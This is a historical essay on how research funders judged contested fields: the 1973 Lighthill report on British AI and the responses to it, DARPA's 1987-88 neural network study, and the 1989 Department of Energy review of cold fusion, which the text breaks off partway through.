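Lighthill asked readers to treat his survey as the "highly personal view" of a layman who had spent two months on the literature, letters and conversations. He charged £491.40 for 39 full days. According to Agar, he wrote to computer scientists at Cambridge, Oxford and Manchester, to the biologist Sydney Brenner, and to several psychologists and speech researchers. He also wrote to Alan Cook, a professor who could speak freely about his Edinburgh colleagues because he was about to leave for Cambridge.

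Michie wrote in his reply that Lighthill had not asked John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nils Nilsson or other leading Americans for their opinions, although the United States was spending at least twenty times as much on the field as Britain. All three names are in Lighthill's list of about fifty sources, but Lighthill said the list covered published work as well as letters and conversations, and he did not mark which was which. Michie is probably right, because the correspondents Agar names all worked in Britain, and McCarthy later described the list as one of authors whose works Lighthill had consulted.

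Lighthill did visit Edinburgh, where Michie's group had built a robot named FREDDY with a camera and a mechanical hand. By 1973 it could pick the parts of a wooden toy out of a heap and put them together. Martin Lam, a former civil servant, looked back at the affair in *Lighthill 17 years on* (Lam, 1990), and Michie described the visit in his reply, *Comments on Martin Lam's article* (Michie, 1990). He recalled that Lighthill asked to see the robot but did not want anyone to run it or the project's leaders to explain it. In 1973, however, Michie had asked whether Lighthill should have asked to see the robotics work while he was there, which implies that he never did. Both versions come from a man with a grievance, but in neither did Lighthill watch the machine work, whereas ALPAC had at least shown machine translations to readers.

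### Categories A, B and C

Lighthill sorted AI research by its ultimate purpose. Category A was advanced automation, which aimed to replace people with machines at particular tasks, such as reading print, recognising speech, translating, assembling products or proving theorems. Category C was computer-based research on the central nervous system, in which scientists built models of the brain or mind and compared them with data from neurobiology and psychology.

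The B in Category B stood for both "bridge" and "building robots". Lighthill used "robot" loosely, for any device or program that mimicked human abilities "without seeking in any useful sphere of human activity to replace human beings". Programs that played chess or moved simulated blocks around a simulated table therefore counted as robots.

Lighthill used these definitions to question whether AI was a single field. He argued that automation belongs with control engineering and computer science, and brain research with psychology and neurobiology. The two share some vocabulary but little else, so AI is a single field only if category B connects them. The main reason to fund category B is what it contributes to the other two categories. If it contributes little, a funder has no reason to support AI as such and can leave the useful parts to engineers and psychologists.

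Lighthill built part of his verdict into his definition of category B. Michie pointed out that a robot that packs parcels went into category A, while a chess program went into category B. Research with an obvious application automatically counted towards one of the other categories, which helps explain why category B seemed to have few applications. Lam mostly defended Lighthill, but in *Comments on Martin Lam's article*, where he and Sparck Jones continued the debate, he saw some justice in the complaint that the classification "mapped only too well on to the judgements".

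Michie had less right than most to object to how Lighthill divided the field, because he had divided it similarly in a 1964 report to the council. He drew it as a dumbbell, with advanced computer science and automation at one end, computer-based research on the nervous system at the other, and a bridge with a question mark in between. Agar thinks the resemblance is so close that Lighthill must have taken his scheme from Michie's, directly or indirectly.

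### The combinatorial explosion and the broken promises

Lighthill then compared the results of 25 years with what ordinary engineering had achieved in the same time. Smith's Aviation had built an automatic landing system for large aircraft with conventional control technology, and the regulator had certified it after demanding a failure rate below one in ten million. Another British firm was selling conventionally programmed machines that measured cells and metal grains in microscope images. Advanced automation had produced nothing as good in pattern recognition. It had succeeded only where programmers had put in a large amount of detailed knowledge about one subject. His favourite example was DENDRAL, an American program that inferred the structure of chemical compounds from the masses of their fragments.

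Lighthill blamed the failure of more ambitious programs on one general cause, the combinatorial explosion. The number of ways to combine things grows far faster than the number of things. For example, a program that reasons by trying out facts three at a time has 120 combinations to examine if it has 10 facts, but about 166 million if it has 1,000. A hundred times as much knowledge makes more than a million times as much work.

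Planning has the same difficulty. A robot that can do any of 10 things at each step has a million possible six-step plans and a trillion possible twelve-step plans. A computer that checks a million plans a second would take one second to check the six-step plans and more than eleven days to check the twelve-step ones. A computer a thousand times faster could check plans only three steps longer in the same time. This is why Lighthill did not expect faster machines to make general methods work.

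Programmers could limit the combinatorial explosion with heuristics, which are rules of thumb for deciding what is worth trying. If a rule leaves two sensible actions at each step instead of ten, there are only 4,096 plans of twelve steps. Lighthill accepted that heuristics worked, but objected that people had supplied them, so the intelligence in the program was human. The best chess programs played like an experienced club player, and he attributed even that to the people who had worked out how to score a position, while the computer contributed speed and reliability.

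Lighthill also criticized the field's promises. He wrote that most researchers admitted to disappointment, and that publicity had claimed more than most of them ever believed. Some "able and respected" scientists, whom he did not name, were still making large claims. They had told him in letters that AI was "another step in the general process of evolution", that the 1980s might bring an all-purpose intelligence with as much knowledge as a person, and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000. Lighthill doubted these forecasts. He added that students of the field generally thought it unrealistic to expect general systems that could learn and handle a large body of knowledge before the end of the century.

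The best result in category B was a program by Terry Winograd, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). It held a typed conversation about imaginary coloured blocks, carried out orders to stack them, and asked for clarification when an order was ambiguous. Lighthill admired it greatly. But he observed that a large computer was only just adequate for slow conversation about a table top, and he expected the combinatorial explosion to prevent the method from being extended to a much wider world. He also credited Winograd's thesis mainly to the study of human language, in category C, so it did little to strengthen the case for category B.

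Lighthill forecast that over the next 25 years automation and brain research would each make substantial progress by moving closer to their neighbouring fields, while category B would continue to disappoint, lose prestige and eventually lose funding. He made no costed recommendations, but he was writing for the body that controlled the money, and a forecast that a subject will lose its funding can easily come true if the funder believes it.

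### The replies

Stuart Sutherland, an experimental psychologist at Sussex, wrote the longest reply. He accepted the three categories but said that B should stand for "basic". In his view, this research had its own aim, which was to find out what kinds of mechanism can produce intelligent behaviour, whether or not brains use them or they are the cheapest way to do a job. He thought the benefits had mostly passed from basic research to other work. For example, the programming languages that Lighthill praised came almost entirely from people in category B.

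Sutherland also gave a scientific reason for building robots. People unknowingly simplify a problem before they give it to a computer, and building a machine that has to take its input from the real world exposes what they have left out. Nobody had realised how messy ordinary visual images are until researchers tried to make machines interpret them. Lighthill had speculated that men build robots to compensate for being unable to give birth. Sutherland replied that a scientist's unconscious motives have nothing to do with the value of his work.

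Sutherland said that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion for years and that finding good heuristics was one of the field's aims. He called Lighthill's doubt that heuristics could cope with large bodies of knowledge "almost an act of faith", since nobody could yet know. This is a fair objection to Lighthill's forecast, but it also applies to optimistic forecasts.

He was much less generous about his own country, Britain, where he thought little first-class basic AI research was going on and much of the work was about seven years behind the leading American laboratories. He advised the council not to spend something like £1 million at once, but to send young people to America, buy a PDP-10, and support any really able individual generously for five to seven years. His comments gave the council a detailed alternative to Lighthill's scepticism in the same volume.

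Roger Needham, a computer scientist at Cambridge, agreed with Lighthill and disputed AI's claim to credit for its by-products. Sixteen years earlier, in research on language, he had met the idea that a program must work on grammar and meaning together, and it was not new then. He called artificial intelligence "a rather pernicious label" for a mixture of activities. He named one general principle that category B had produced, a theorem by Peter Hart, Nilsson and Bertram Raphael about using estimates to find the shortest route, but he doubted that there were many more to find. Their method, A*, grew out of a robot project in California and is now a standard way of finding routes, so the kind of work Lighthill doubted did produce something of practical use.

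Longuet-Higgins welcomed the report, and Bushell places him firmly on Lighthill's side. He did agree with Lighthill that AI's main justification was what it could reveal about human thought, but he disagreed on one point he considered important. Lighthill seemed to value models of the brain's physical circuits above models of the mind's procedures, which Longuet-Higgins compared to studying a computer's hardware and ignoring its software. He proposed the name "cognitive science" for the study of those procedures, and said he sympathized with Sutherland's version of category B.

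Michie compared FREDDY to a wind tunnel, which is equipment for testing aerodynamics. Aerodynamics, rather than the tunnel, connects aircraft design with the study of bird flight. He hoped for a similar theory of intelligence and listed some early pieces of it, including methods of shortening a search without changing its answer. He was less persuasive about how a funder should judge the work. He wanted researchers to choose their own problems and be judged by how far they advanced computer programming, which would hardly have reassured an official who already suspected the field of overselling itself.

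The Americans responded outside the volume, starting with a protest letter to Flowers from Nilsson and ten others in May 1973. In his 1974 *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, McCarthy argued that Lighthill had overlooked the field's main scientific activity, the study of problem solving for its own sake. He wrote that chess requires looking ahead whether the player is made of neurons or transistors. He also argued that the landing system worked because radio beams guided the aircraft to a straight, cleared runway, and that a plane would need AI if it had to find a dirt strip by sight and avoid the cows on it.

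McCarthy wrote that "Lighthill had his shot at AI and missed", but he also asked whether the field had deserved the criticism. He thought too many researchers got a computer to do something new and published the result without explaining how the program worked or what anyone could learn from it. He also wished that inventors of general theories of intelligence would be more guarded about their hopes. McCarthy himself had bet £250 that a program would play much better chess by 1978, and he lost. His opponent was the chess master David Levy, one of Lighthill's sources.

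### The televised debate

The BBC televised the argument in *Lighthill Controversy Debate at the Royal Institution* (1973), recorded in June, in which Lighthill debated Michie, Gregory and McCarthy. *Outline of Debate Presentation* (McCarthy, 1973) shows that McCarthy planned to open with the same point about intellectual mechanisms. He noted that Lighthill had not even recognised it as a proposition to refute.

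Viewers did not see the exchange that McCarthy most wanted them to see. In *Lessons from the Lighthill Flap* (McCarthy, 1990), he recalled telling Lighthill that scientists had studied turbulence for a hundred years without fully understanding it. Turbulence was part of Lighthill's own field, so the comparison should have made him more patient with AI. Lighthill replied that it was time to give up on turbulence, and McCarthy was "completely floored". McCarthy added that other researchers did not give up and made considerable advances.

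In a letter to the BBC producer soon after the broadcast, McCarthy (1974) gave a milder version of the remark, in which Lighthill said that hydrodynamics was "to some extent played out". The letter was written much closer to the event, so its wording is probably more accurate. McCarthy told the producer that the editing was fair and that he regretted only that this remark had been cut, because it would have let scientists compare Lighthill's pessimism about AI with his pessimism about his own field. Even the milder version supports McCarthy's view that the comparison was useful. Lighthill was readier than most scientists to decide that a hard problem was no longer worth the effort, and was not simply prejudiced against a subject he did not know.

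### How the predictions turned out

Lam reviewed Lighthill's specific judgements in 1990, when most of the 25 years had passed. The table compares Lam's findings with the situation today.

| Subject | Lighthill in 1972 | Lam in 1990 | Today |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handwriting | "Completely out of reach" | Mainly still true, apart from checking signatures; postcodes might be next | Phones and postal sorting machines read it |
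| Ordinary speech | Large sums "wholly wasted"; learning feasible only for tiny vocabularies | Nothing on the market for continuous speech; prototypes with about 2,000 words | Phones take dictation in many languages |
| Translation | Poor prospects for a program versatile enough to sell | Better than Lighthill expected; several systems on sale, all needing human editing | Free, almost instant and in everyday use |
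| Programs that compose their own lessons | Not worth starting in the 1970s | Still no such programs, though existing ones adapted better to the learner | Chatbots explain most subjects and write exercises |
| Robots | Negligible hope of human-level hand-eye coordination | General vision still out of reach; factory robots welded and painted as instructed | Robots drive taxis and sort parcels; household robots lag well behind |

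Lam concluded that Lighthill had probably got more right than wrong. Lighthill's critics disputed his competence to judge. Michie said he had left out most of the recent advances, and McCarthy compared his omission of new work in logic to a history of physics without quarks. But these complaints have little bearing on the five subjects in the table, because anyone could check those by looking at what was on sale.

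Lighthill refused to speculate beyond 2000, so it would be unfair to judge his forecasts only by what exists today. His forecast ran to 1997, and his scepticism about speech and translation held up for almost exactly that long. In 1997 Dragon Systems began selling a program for continuous dictation, and the search engine AltaVista offered free translation on the web. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion the same year. The letter-writers who expected human-level machines in the 1980s, or superhuman ones by 2000, were wrong by decades. The view that general learning systems would not arrive in the twentieth century was correct.

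A research council, however, pays for work that may take 25 years to succeed. Frederick Jelinek's group at IBM began its statistical work on speech in 1972, the same year Lighthill called the money spent on recognizing ordinary speech wasted. His remark was a harsh but defensible description of the results so far. It was a false negative as guidance on what to fund next, because a funder who followed it would have turned down the research that eventually solved the problem.

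Lighthill's explanation held up less well than his dates. He thought programs would succeed to the extent that people supplied them with detailed knowledge of a narrow subject. That described the expert systems of the 1980s well, since they applied rules taken from human specialists. Lam's examples were XCON and XSEL, which helped a manufacturer configure its computers and, by his estimate, had close to 20,000–30,000 rules. But the systems that now transcribe, translate and teach acquired most of their knowledge by learning from enormous amounts of data, and a single model can often do all three. Lighthill had considered learning impractical for all but the smallest vocabularies.

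Lighthill did see some value in the research that led to these systems. His category C included speculative work on neural networks, which imitate in simplified form how nerve cells connect. Williams, Galanos and Yang write in *A Short History of the Early Years of Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh* that Longuet-Higgins's group had built an early neural network by 1969, and that Longuet-Higgins supervised the doctoral thesis of Geoffrey Hinton, who later helped bring neural networks back into favour.

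### How an unread report moved committees

Most of the people the report influenced had never read it. Lam offered an explanation based on his time as an official member of a Research Requirements Board, which advised the government on research, and on his jury service in the same period. The members of both groups were sensible people of goodwill, but neither group formed a view on its own. They sat in awkward silence until someone said something definite, such as "That policeman was a liar" on the jury. The others were grateful to have something to agree with, and a collective judgement formed around it.

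Lam thought Lighthill had done the same for the scientific establishment. Committees unsure about AI would otherwise have kept deciding sometimes for it and sometimes against it, but hearing that an eminent man opposed it was enough to turn them against it. Lighthill's qualifications about "definite" promise in two of the three categories had no effect on people who knew only that the report was unfavourable.

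The analogy is one official's recollection, and nobody has tested it on the council's committees. It fits the odd fact that a survey with no costed recommendations had more influence than a formal review that recommended more support. It also suggests that publishing four replies would not help much, since committee members who have not read the report will not have read the replies either.

### The British aftermath

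Michie dated the end of the Freddy project to February 1973, two months before the council published the report. Williams and colleagues date Freddy II to 1973–1976, so some of the work evidently continued. Michie also wrote that the collapse of funding drove trained researchers abroad and that the most gifted were the most likely to leave, but he did not say how many left. Edinburgh's Department of Artificial Intelligence had shrunk to four academic staff by 1979.

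The university's own quarrels caused part of this. In 1974 a university committee under the physicist Norman Feather recommended keeping AI research but replacing the School of Artificial Intelligence with a single department. Michie got a separate unit for his own work, and Longuet-Higgins left for Sussex. Howe explains that the university ordered the inquiry because an earlier reorganisation had failed to reduce tensions between senior staff. The university might well have broken up the school even without Lighthill's report.

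Michie thought the worst damage was the separation of research on machines from research on minds, which he called a "shotgun divorce". Officials felt able to support one or the other, but not the work in between. Yet in his 1973 reply he had proposed that the council's Engineering Board fund the side of AI nearer to automation and its Science Board the side nearer to psychology. He had wanted both boards to support a connected subject, and believed that Lighthill's report had left the work connecting the two sides without funding. In a 1986 interview, Lighthill described his role as "damping down the enthusiasm" for cooperation between biologists and computer scientists.

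Work done at Edinburgh during the lean years helped to revive British AI. David Warren had developed a version of the programming language Prolog there that strongly influenced Japan's Fifth Generation project, a large government programme of the 1980s to build intelligent computers. Britain responded to the project in 1983 with the Alvey Programme, which paid companies and universities to work together on information technology. Edinburgh's AI department grew from 4 academic staff to 15.

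According to Michie, Alvey's officials were still so wary of Lighthill's verdict that they carefully avoided the words "artificial intelligence" and wrote of "intelligent knowledge-based systems" instead. Planning and logic programming fitted easily under the new name, but machine learning did not, so it had to rely partly on private and commercial support. Lam quotes an official reviewer's estimate that Alvey added 150 to 200 professional staff to academic AI research. He thought this showed a build-up of resources more than any useful product.

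In October 1982, while the programme was taking shape, Needham and the mathematician Peter Swinnerton-Dyer wrote a paper on British AI research that recommended a significant upgrading of staff and facilities at Edinburgh. Both men had been among Lighthill's sources, and Needham had endorsed his conclusions in 1973. In November, Lighthill wrote to the council's chairman that the changes after his report had done a great deal of good.

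Nobody can say how British AI would have developed without the report. Lam argued that Lighthill's predictions could not have been self-fulfilling, because research continued around the world. Michie answered that progress in America and Japan was no comfort to British researchers who had lost their jobs. Both are right, because Lam was discussing the accuracy of the forecasts and Michie the harm they did. The field was also tiny. Karen Sparck Jones, a computer scientist at Cambridge, estimated in 1990 that her university had about twenty-five times as many graduate students in biology as in AI, and she found it surprising that AI had achieved as much as it had.

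### Why Lighthill judged as he did

Agar argues that Lighthill acted on a lifelong principle that the best research is closely tied to practical problems. Plenty of evidence supports this. Lighthill had delayed a famous paper on jet noise for sixteen months to rewrite it for engine designers. He had directed the Royal Aircraft Establishment, a government research centre, and in 1962 he told applied mathematicians that a successful school needs close contact with the places that use its work.

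The principle does not explain everything. Lighthill praised category C as the pursuit of knowledge "for its own sake", so usefulness cannot have been his only test. He seems to have wanted research that had to be tested against something outside itself, either a customer's needs or a body of experimental data. Michie had also sought customers. He and Howe had set up a company in 1969 to sell a programming language that the department had developed. Agar himself asks whether Lighthill ignored this or did not know about it.

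The historian James Fleck, writing in 1982, focused more on Edinburgh. He wrote that AI's concentration of talent, "surfeit of publicity" and freedom to do research with little teaching had made it unpopular with departments that carried heavy teaching loads. He also described Michie's style of running large projects as "rather swashbuckling". Fleck's account helps explain why a critical report found a receptive audience and is consistent with Howe's recollection of why the council wanted one, but it does not explain why Lighthill thought a theory of intelligence unlikely.

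Michie attributed the report's conclusions to Britain's practice of asking experts in other fields to settle controversies, and said Lighthill knew too little to understand what he was condemning. He praised ALPAC, whose chairman at least knew the technical area. Lam replied that officials cannot rely on the people whose money is at stake, and that a man with Lighthill's range was about as good an outsider as they could hope for. But Sutherland was something of an outsider too. He wrote in August 1972 that he was not an expert in AI, and he was blunt about the quality of British research although he worked at one of the two universities that stood to gain. He reviewed the same field in the same summer as Lighthill and concluded that category B was the part most worth saving.

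## DARPA's study of neural networks, 1987–1988

In 1988 a review for DARPA recommended years of support for neural networks, which most AI researchers had dismissed two decades earlier. Neural network researchers ran much of the review, but one of its panels compared their systems with ordinary engineering, problem by problem, and reported several embarrassing results. DARPA then funded a short trial before deciding on anything larger.

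### What *Perceptrons* proved

A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections, each with an adjustable strength called a weight. A unit multiplies each input by its weight, adds up the results, and switches on if the total exceeds a threshold. Programmers run a training procedure that shows the network examples and adjusts the weights when its answers are wrong, rather than writing rules for the task. The best-known early version was the perceptron, which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed in the late 1950s. It had one layer of adjustable weights.

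In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT proved that such a machine cannot learn some simple distinctions. Suppose a unit has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should switch on when exactly one of them is 1. It must stay off when both are 0, so its threshold cannot be below zero. It must switch on when either input alone is 1, so each weight must exceed the threshold. But then the two weights together also exceed the threshold, and the unit wrongly switches on when both inputs are 1. They also proved that machines whose units each see only a small part of the image have related limits on larger tasks, such as telling whether a figure is all in one piece.

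Adding another layer solves the problem. If one unit detects "either" and another detects "both", an output unit that adds "either" and subtracts "both" is right every time. But in 1969 nobody had a good general method for training the units in the middle. Minsky and Papert only had an intuition that extending perceptrons to several layers would prove "sterile", but many readers took the book as proof that neural networks had no future.

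*Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) describes a controversy that closed in the late 1960s and reopened twenty years later. In a later article, Olazaran attributed the official reading of the book to the rise of symbolic AI, which works with explicit symbols and rules, and to that approach's need for legitimacy. He generally holds that one side's superiority results from the closing of a controversy, so it cannot explain why the controversy closed. This view fits the belief about many-layered networks, which nobody had proved, but it fits the theorems badly because they were correct regardless of who controlled the grants.

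It also leaves out much of the reason the question reopened. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that a procedure called backpropagation could train the middle layers. The procedure starts from the error in the output and works backwards, calculating how much each weight contributed to that error.

### Who ran the study

Interest in neural networks grew quickly after that. About 2,000 people attended a conference on them in San Diego in the summer of 1987, and start-ups were raising venture capital. Jasper Lupo of DARPA's Tactical Technology Office asked for position papers and received almost 300. He also had Lincoln Laboratory, a defence research centre at MIT, organise a national study, which ran from October 1987 to February 1988. The full report is Lincoln Laboratory's *DARPA Neural Network Study* (1989).

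The terms of reference called for five technical panels and a sixth to write a programme plan for DARPA. The organisers had therefore arranged to plan spending on neural networks before anyone had established that DARPA should fund them.

Bernard Widrow of Stanford directed the study. He had worked on neural networks since about 1960, when he and his student Marcian Hoff devised a widely used rule for adjusting weights. His four technical consultants, Gail Carpenter, Leon Cooper, Stephen Grossberg and John Hopfield, were all prominent in the field and joined the panel that planned the programme. At least nine of the thirteen researchers who gave technical talks at the opening symposium had a post in the study. The panel on computing tools included employees of HNC, TRW and SAIC, companies that made some of the machines the panel was comparing.

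The 55 people on the technical panels included military engineers and chip designers as well as neural network researchers, so it is hard to say exactly how many were already committed to neural networks. Many of the committed members were very able. Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton, for example, both sat on the theory panel and later shared the Turing Award for their work on reinforcement learning.

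A steering committee that included three former directors of DARPA gave the study some distance from the field. Minsky gave a talk titled "Progress in Neural Networks?" at a workshop twelve days after the study opened, but most of the roughly 250 presentations the panels heard came from people working on neural networks or hardware for them. The physicist Richard Feynman, who died shortly before the study ended, probably had more effect. He asked what neural networks were good for, how anyone knew, and how well other methods did the same job. Panel members repeated his questions throughout the study.

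### Seventy-seven applications

The applications panel heard about 77 systems and counted four as in practical use. A program from Nestor assessed loan applicants. GTE was installing a network to monitor a light-bulb production line, and Intel had a device that recognised 100 spoken words. The fourth, the adaptive equaliser, corrected distortion in almost all long-distance telephone systems.

The equaliser was by far the most successful application, and it usually used Widrow and Hoff's rule. But it had only one unit, and the panel that assessed the technology did not really consider it a neural network. Excluding it left the field with very little to show customers.

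The applications panel blamed the poor showing on a lack of funding. This was plausible because DARPA had largely abandoned the subject after the perceptron dispute, but advocates of any neglected field can offer the same explanation.

Slow hardware was another excuse, and the reviewers quantified it. They measured a machine's speed by how many connections it could process per second, each requiring a multiplication and an addition. Typical machines processed about 10 million, while the reviewers estimated about a billion for a fly and 10 million billion for a person. They expected new chips and optical devices to reach about a trillion within five or six years, and warned that without better machines the field "will once again drift off into the wilderness".

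### Comparisons with conventional methods

The technology assessment panel, led by Edward Posner of the California Institute of Technology, took up Feynman's question about other methods. It looked for studies that compared a neural network with a conventional method on the same problem, and found few careful ones. The panel had no time to run its own tests, so it worked from published results and talks.

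They were hardest on a famous result by Hopfield, one of the study's consultants. In 1986 he and David Tank had applied a network to the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route that visits every city on a list once. Their network handled at most 30 cities and never came within 17% of the best route. A conventional algorithm from the early 1970s could handle 50,000 cities and come within 2%. Two researchers at Edinburgh had also failed to reproduce Hopfield and Tank's results. With only ten cities, their version produced a valid route 8% of the time.

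Posner's panel concluded from the comparison that neural networks had contributed little to the travelling salesman problem. In the same volume, the theory panel listed that problem among the demonstrations that had revived interest in the field. Someone who read only the theory panel's account would have drawn the opposite conclusion.

NETtalk, another celebrated system, learned to turn written English into speech sounds. Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg trained it in one summer on the 1,000 most common words. It learned those almost perfectly but got only 77% of a 20,000-word dictionary right, far below the commercial system DECtalk. DECtalk's pronunciation rules, though, had taken about three years to write. Dennis Klatt, whose research DECtalk was based on, thought NETtalk processed too few letters at a time to ever match it, and Posner's panel accepted his opinion. Klatt was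 probably the best-informed judge available, but NETtalk was a rival to his own work.

Neural networks did better at recognising patterns. Paul Gorman and Sejnowski trained one to distinguish the sonar echoes of a metal cylinder from those of a rock, and it was right about 90% of the time. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels each new echo according to the most similar known ones, scored 82.7%, and a trained human listener scored 88%. In theory, the best possible classifier makes at least half as many errors as a nearest-neighbour one, which put the maximum accuracy at about 91.4%, close to the network's score. But the test covered only two objects on a sandy seabed, and a navy would need to distinguish many more.

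A comparison on laser radar images was much weaker. Dennis Ruck, an Air Force captain, found that a network recognised 86.4% of the tanks in his test images, against 76.5% for a nearest-neighbour classifier. But the network used 22 measurements of each image, while the nearest-neighbour classifier used ten. When Ruck gave the network only four, its score fell to 59.1%. More than three-quarters of the training images showed tanks, and a program that answered "tank" every time would have recognised every tank. Posner's panel noticed the small database and the unequal measurements but still called the network competitive.

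The clearest win came from Alan Lapedes and Robert Farber of Los Alamos, whose network predicted a chaotic series of numbers more accurately than the standard methods. Overall, Posner's panel judged that neural networks had matched or slightly beaten conventional methods in a significant number of cases. It also wrote that the networks had not yet shown most of the benefits of greatest interest, including the speed expected from special hardware.

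### The proposal and the trial

Widrow wrote that the field "has to prove its worthiness" by solving important problems in a "unique and superior way". Posner's panel explained how DARPA could test this. It recommended that DARPA set performance criteria, supply benchmark problems and data, examine failures as well as successes, and review progress every year or two. It advised against one large, highly visible project with rigid milestones. The panel's plan combined staged funding, in which a funder releases money in steps after agreed reviews, with the kind of common-task evaluation that DARPA was already imposing on speech research.

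*Military Funding*, an essay from Swarthmore College, puts the resulting proposal at $390 million over eight years. DARPA committed much less. The Scientist's *Funding Briefs* described a two-year "seed grant" programme to explore what advantages neural networks had over conventional computers. In November 1988, the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* reported that the agency would spend $33 million over 17 months and review the results before deciding whether to spend more.

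That was about 8% of the proposed total, but yearly funding was almost half what the full plan implied, so the trial was serious. DARPA had mainly shortened the commitment, which meant it could stop after 17 months without having to admit that an eight-year programme had failed.

Lupo wrote in the study's foreword that neural networks would provide the next major advance in computing, and *Military Funding* quotes him as announcing, "The future of machine intelligence is not AI". The condition was more valuable because an official that enthusiastic might well have spent the whole sum at once without it.

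### The 1990s

It is unclear what DARPA concluded from the results of its trial, or how much of the $390 million it eventually spent. Its larger AI programme, Strategic Computing, began in 1983 and aimed to develop faster computers and intelligent machines. It cost more than $1 billion and, according to War on the Rocks, faded "into embarrassed obscurity" in the early 1990s.

DARPA had also agreed to fund a history of its Strategic Computing programme. In *Strategic Computing*, Roland and Shiman (2002) recall that writing the history was very difficult and that the contract ended before they had finished. *ARPA and SCI*, a review of their book, calls the programme's results mixed and suggests that it was too early for many of its goals. Work on neural networks had a similar problem with timing.

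Neural network research made some progress in the 1990s, most visibly at Bell Labs, where Yann LeCun and his colleagues developed networks that banks used to read handwritten cheques. In speech recognition, though, the statistical methods developed from Jelinek's work still performed better. By the end of the decade many researchers preferred newer learning methods that performed as well as neural networks and took less trial and error to get working. Posner's panel had found much the same in 1988, when it concluded that neural networks did well on some kinds of pattern but had no general advantage.

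### Was the study right?

Given the evidence available in 1988, DARPA's decision was better than the study behind it. The study group had so many advocates that it was unlikely to recommend against funding. Its evidence justified a trial, but not an eight-year commitment. Backpropagation had removed the main technical objection, and the sonar and prediction results were good enough to be worth trying to repeat on harder problems. The advocates also deserve credit for publishing comparisons that weakened their case.

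The recommendation held up better than the reasoning behind it. The reviewers correctly picked vision, speech and robotics as promising areas, but they expected neural networks to find only a "niche" beside other methods. Posner's panel thought neural networks were unlikely to contribute anything to speech synthesis, a field they now dominate. It also doubted that associative memories, networks that recall a whole pattern from a fragment, had much practical importance, though Hopfield later shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics with Hinton largely for inventing one.

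The hardware forecast was wrong by almost twenty years. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton won an image recognition contest by a wide margin, using a network trained by backpropagation. They ran it on two graphics processors made for video games, each of which could in principle process nearly 800 billion connections per second. The reviewers had expected analogue chips or optics to pass that speed by about 1994. The winners also had 1.2 million labelled photographs, while Gorman and Sejnowski had trained their sonar network on 104 echoes.

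Data and computing power therefore explain much more of the later success than DARPA's $33 million does. Backpropagation was already two years old when the study ended, and Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams had developed it with money from the Office of Naval Research and a private foundation. The Navy continued to fund neural network research. The Office of Naval Research's *Science to Applications A Decade of Neural Network Research* (1995) reports that a network monitoring helicopter transmissions had found a previously unknown fault in an aircraft in service. Bell Labs funded LeCun's work, and from 2004 a Canadian research institute supported Hinton, LeCun and others when neural networks were out of favour again.

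DARPA's money may have kept some people in the field who would otherwise have left, and its interest probably made the subject more respectable. Nobody can measure either effect. If DARPA had refused to fund neural network research in 1988, the field would probably have been smaller for some years, but it would still have had other funders, and the video game industry would still have produced the processors it needed.

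## The US Department of Energy's reviews of cold fusion, 1989 and 2004

In 1989 the US Department of Energy had to decide whether to fund cold fusion, the supposed fusing of atomic nuclei in a jar of water at room temperature. A panel of scientists reviewed the claim for six months and advised against any special funding. In 2004 eighteen new reviewers came to much the same conclusion. In the decades since the first review, nobody has built a cell that reliably produces heat from fusion.

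### What Fleischmann and Pons announced

On March 23, 1989, the University of Utah announced that two chemists, Stanley Pons of Utah and Martin Fleischmann of the University of Southampton, had achieved sustained nuclear fusion in a simple experiment. They had passed a current for days between palladium and platinum electrodes in heavy water, which contains deuterium in place of ordinary hydrogen. Palladium absorbs large amounts of deuterium, and they believed that deuterium nuclei were fusing inside the metal. Pons told reporters that the palladium gave out about four and a half times as much energy as they put in.

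Conventional fusion needs temperatures of millions of degrees and very large machines, so a version that worked on a laboratory bench would have been enormously valuable. Physics Today reported in December 1989 that the University of Utah's president, Chase Peterson, had suggested that Congress contribute $25–40 million towards a $100 million cold fusion institute there. Members of a House subcommittee had already agreed to move $5 million from magnetic fusion to cold fusion, but the full committee refused.

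The claim rested on excess heat, meaning more heat than the electricity could account for. *Cold Fusion Research* (1989), by a panel of the department's Energy Research Advisory Board, explains why this is hard to measure. Some of the electrical energy splits the heavy water into deuterium and oxygen, which carry that energy away as they bubble out. To allow for this, experimenters subtracted 1.527 watts per ampere of current. With one ampere at 5 volts, for example, they would supply 5 watts, expect about 3.5 watts of heat and count anything more as excess. But if the gases recombined inside the cell, all 5 watts would become heat, and they would record an excess of about 1.5 watts without any fusion. Only two of Fleischmann and Pons's nine cells showed an excess larger than the allowance, and only slightly larger.

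Fusion products would have been much better evidence. When two deuterium nuclei fuse, they produce helium-3 and a neutron about half the time, and tritium and a proton the other half. About once in ten million times, they produce helium-4 and a gamma ray. One watt of heat requires about 1.7 trillion fusions a second, which would release nearly a trillion neutrons, enough to endanger anyone standing beside the cell. Fleischmann and Pons reported a billion times fewer neutrons than their heat implied. Steven Jones, at nearby Brigham Young University, separately reported no heat and only about one neutron every ten seconds.

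### The panel and its visits

The energy secretary, James Watkins, asked for a review on April 24, a month after the announcement. He wanted the panel to assess the experiments and theory, identify research that might explain them, and advise the department on what to do next. He did not make practical usefulness a criterion. The panel concluded separately that cold fusion did not promise useful energy and that the evidence for a nuclear process was not convincing. It added that a few unexplained neutrons would be scientifically interesting even if they had no practical use.

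The panel had 23 members, including its two chairmen, John Huizenga, a nuclear chemist at Rochester, and Norman Ramsey, a Harvard physicist who won a Nobel Prize while the panel was at work. Nine members were chemists, among them Allen Bard and Larry Faulkner, who had written a standard textbook on electrochemistry. The others included nuclear physicists, materials scientists, geologists and engineers. Cold fusion was too new to have its own specialists, but the members knew the techniques it depended on.

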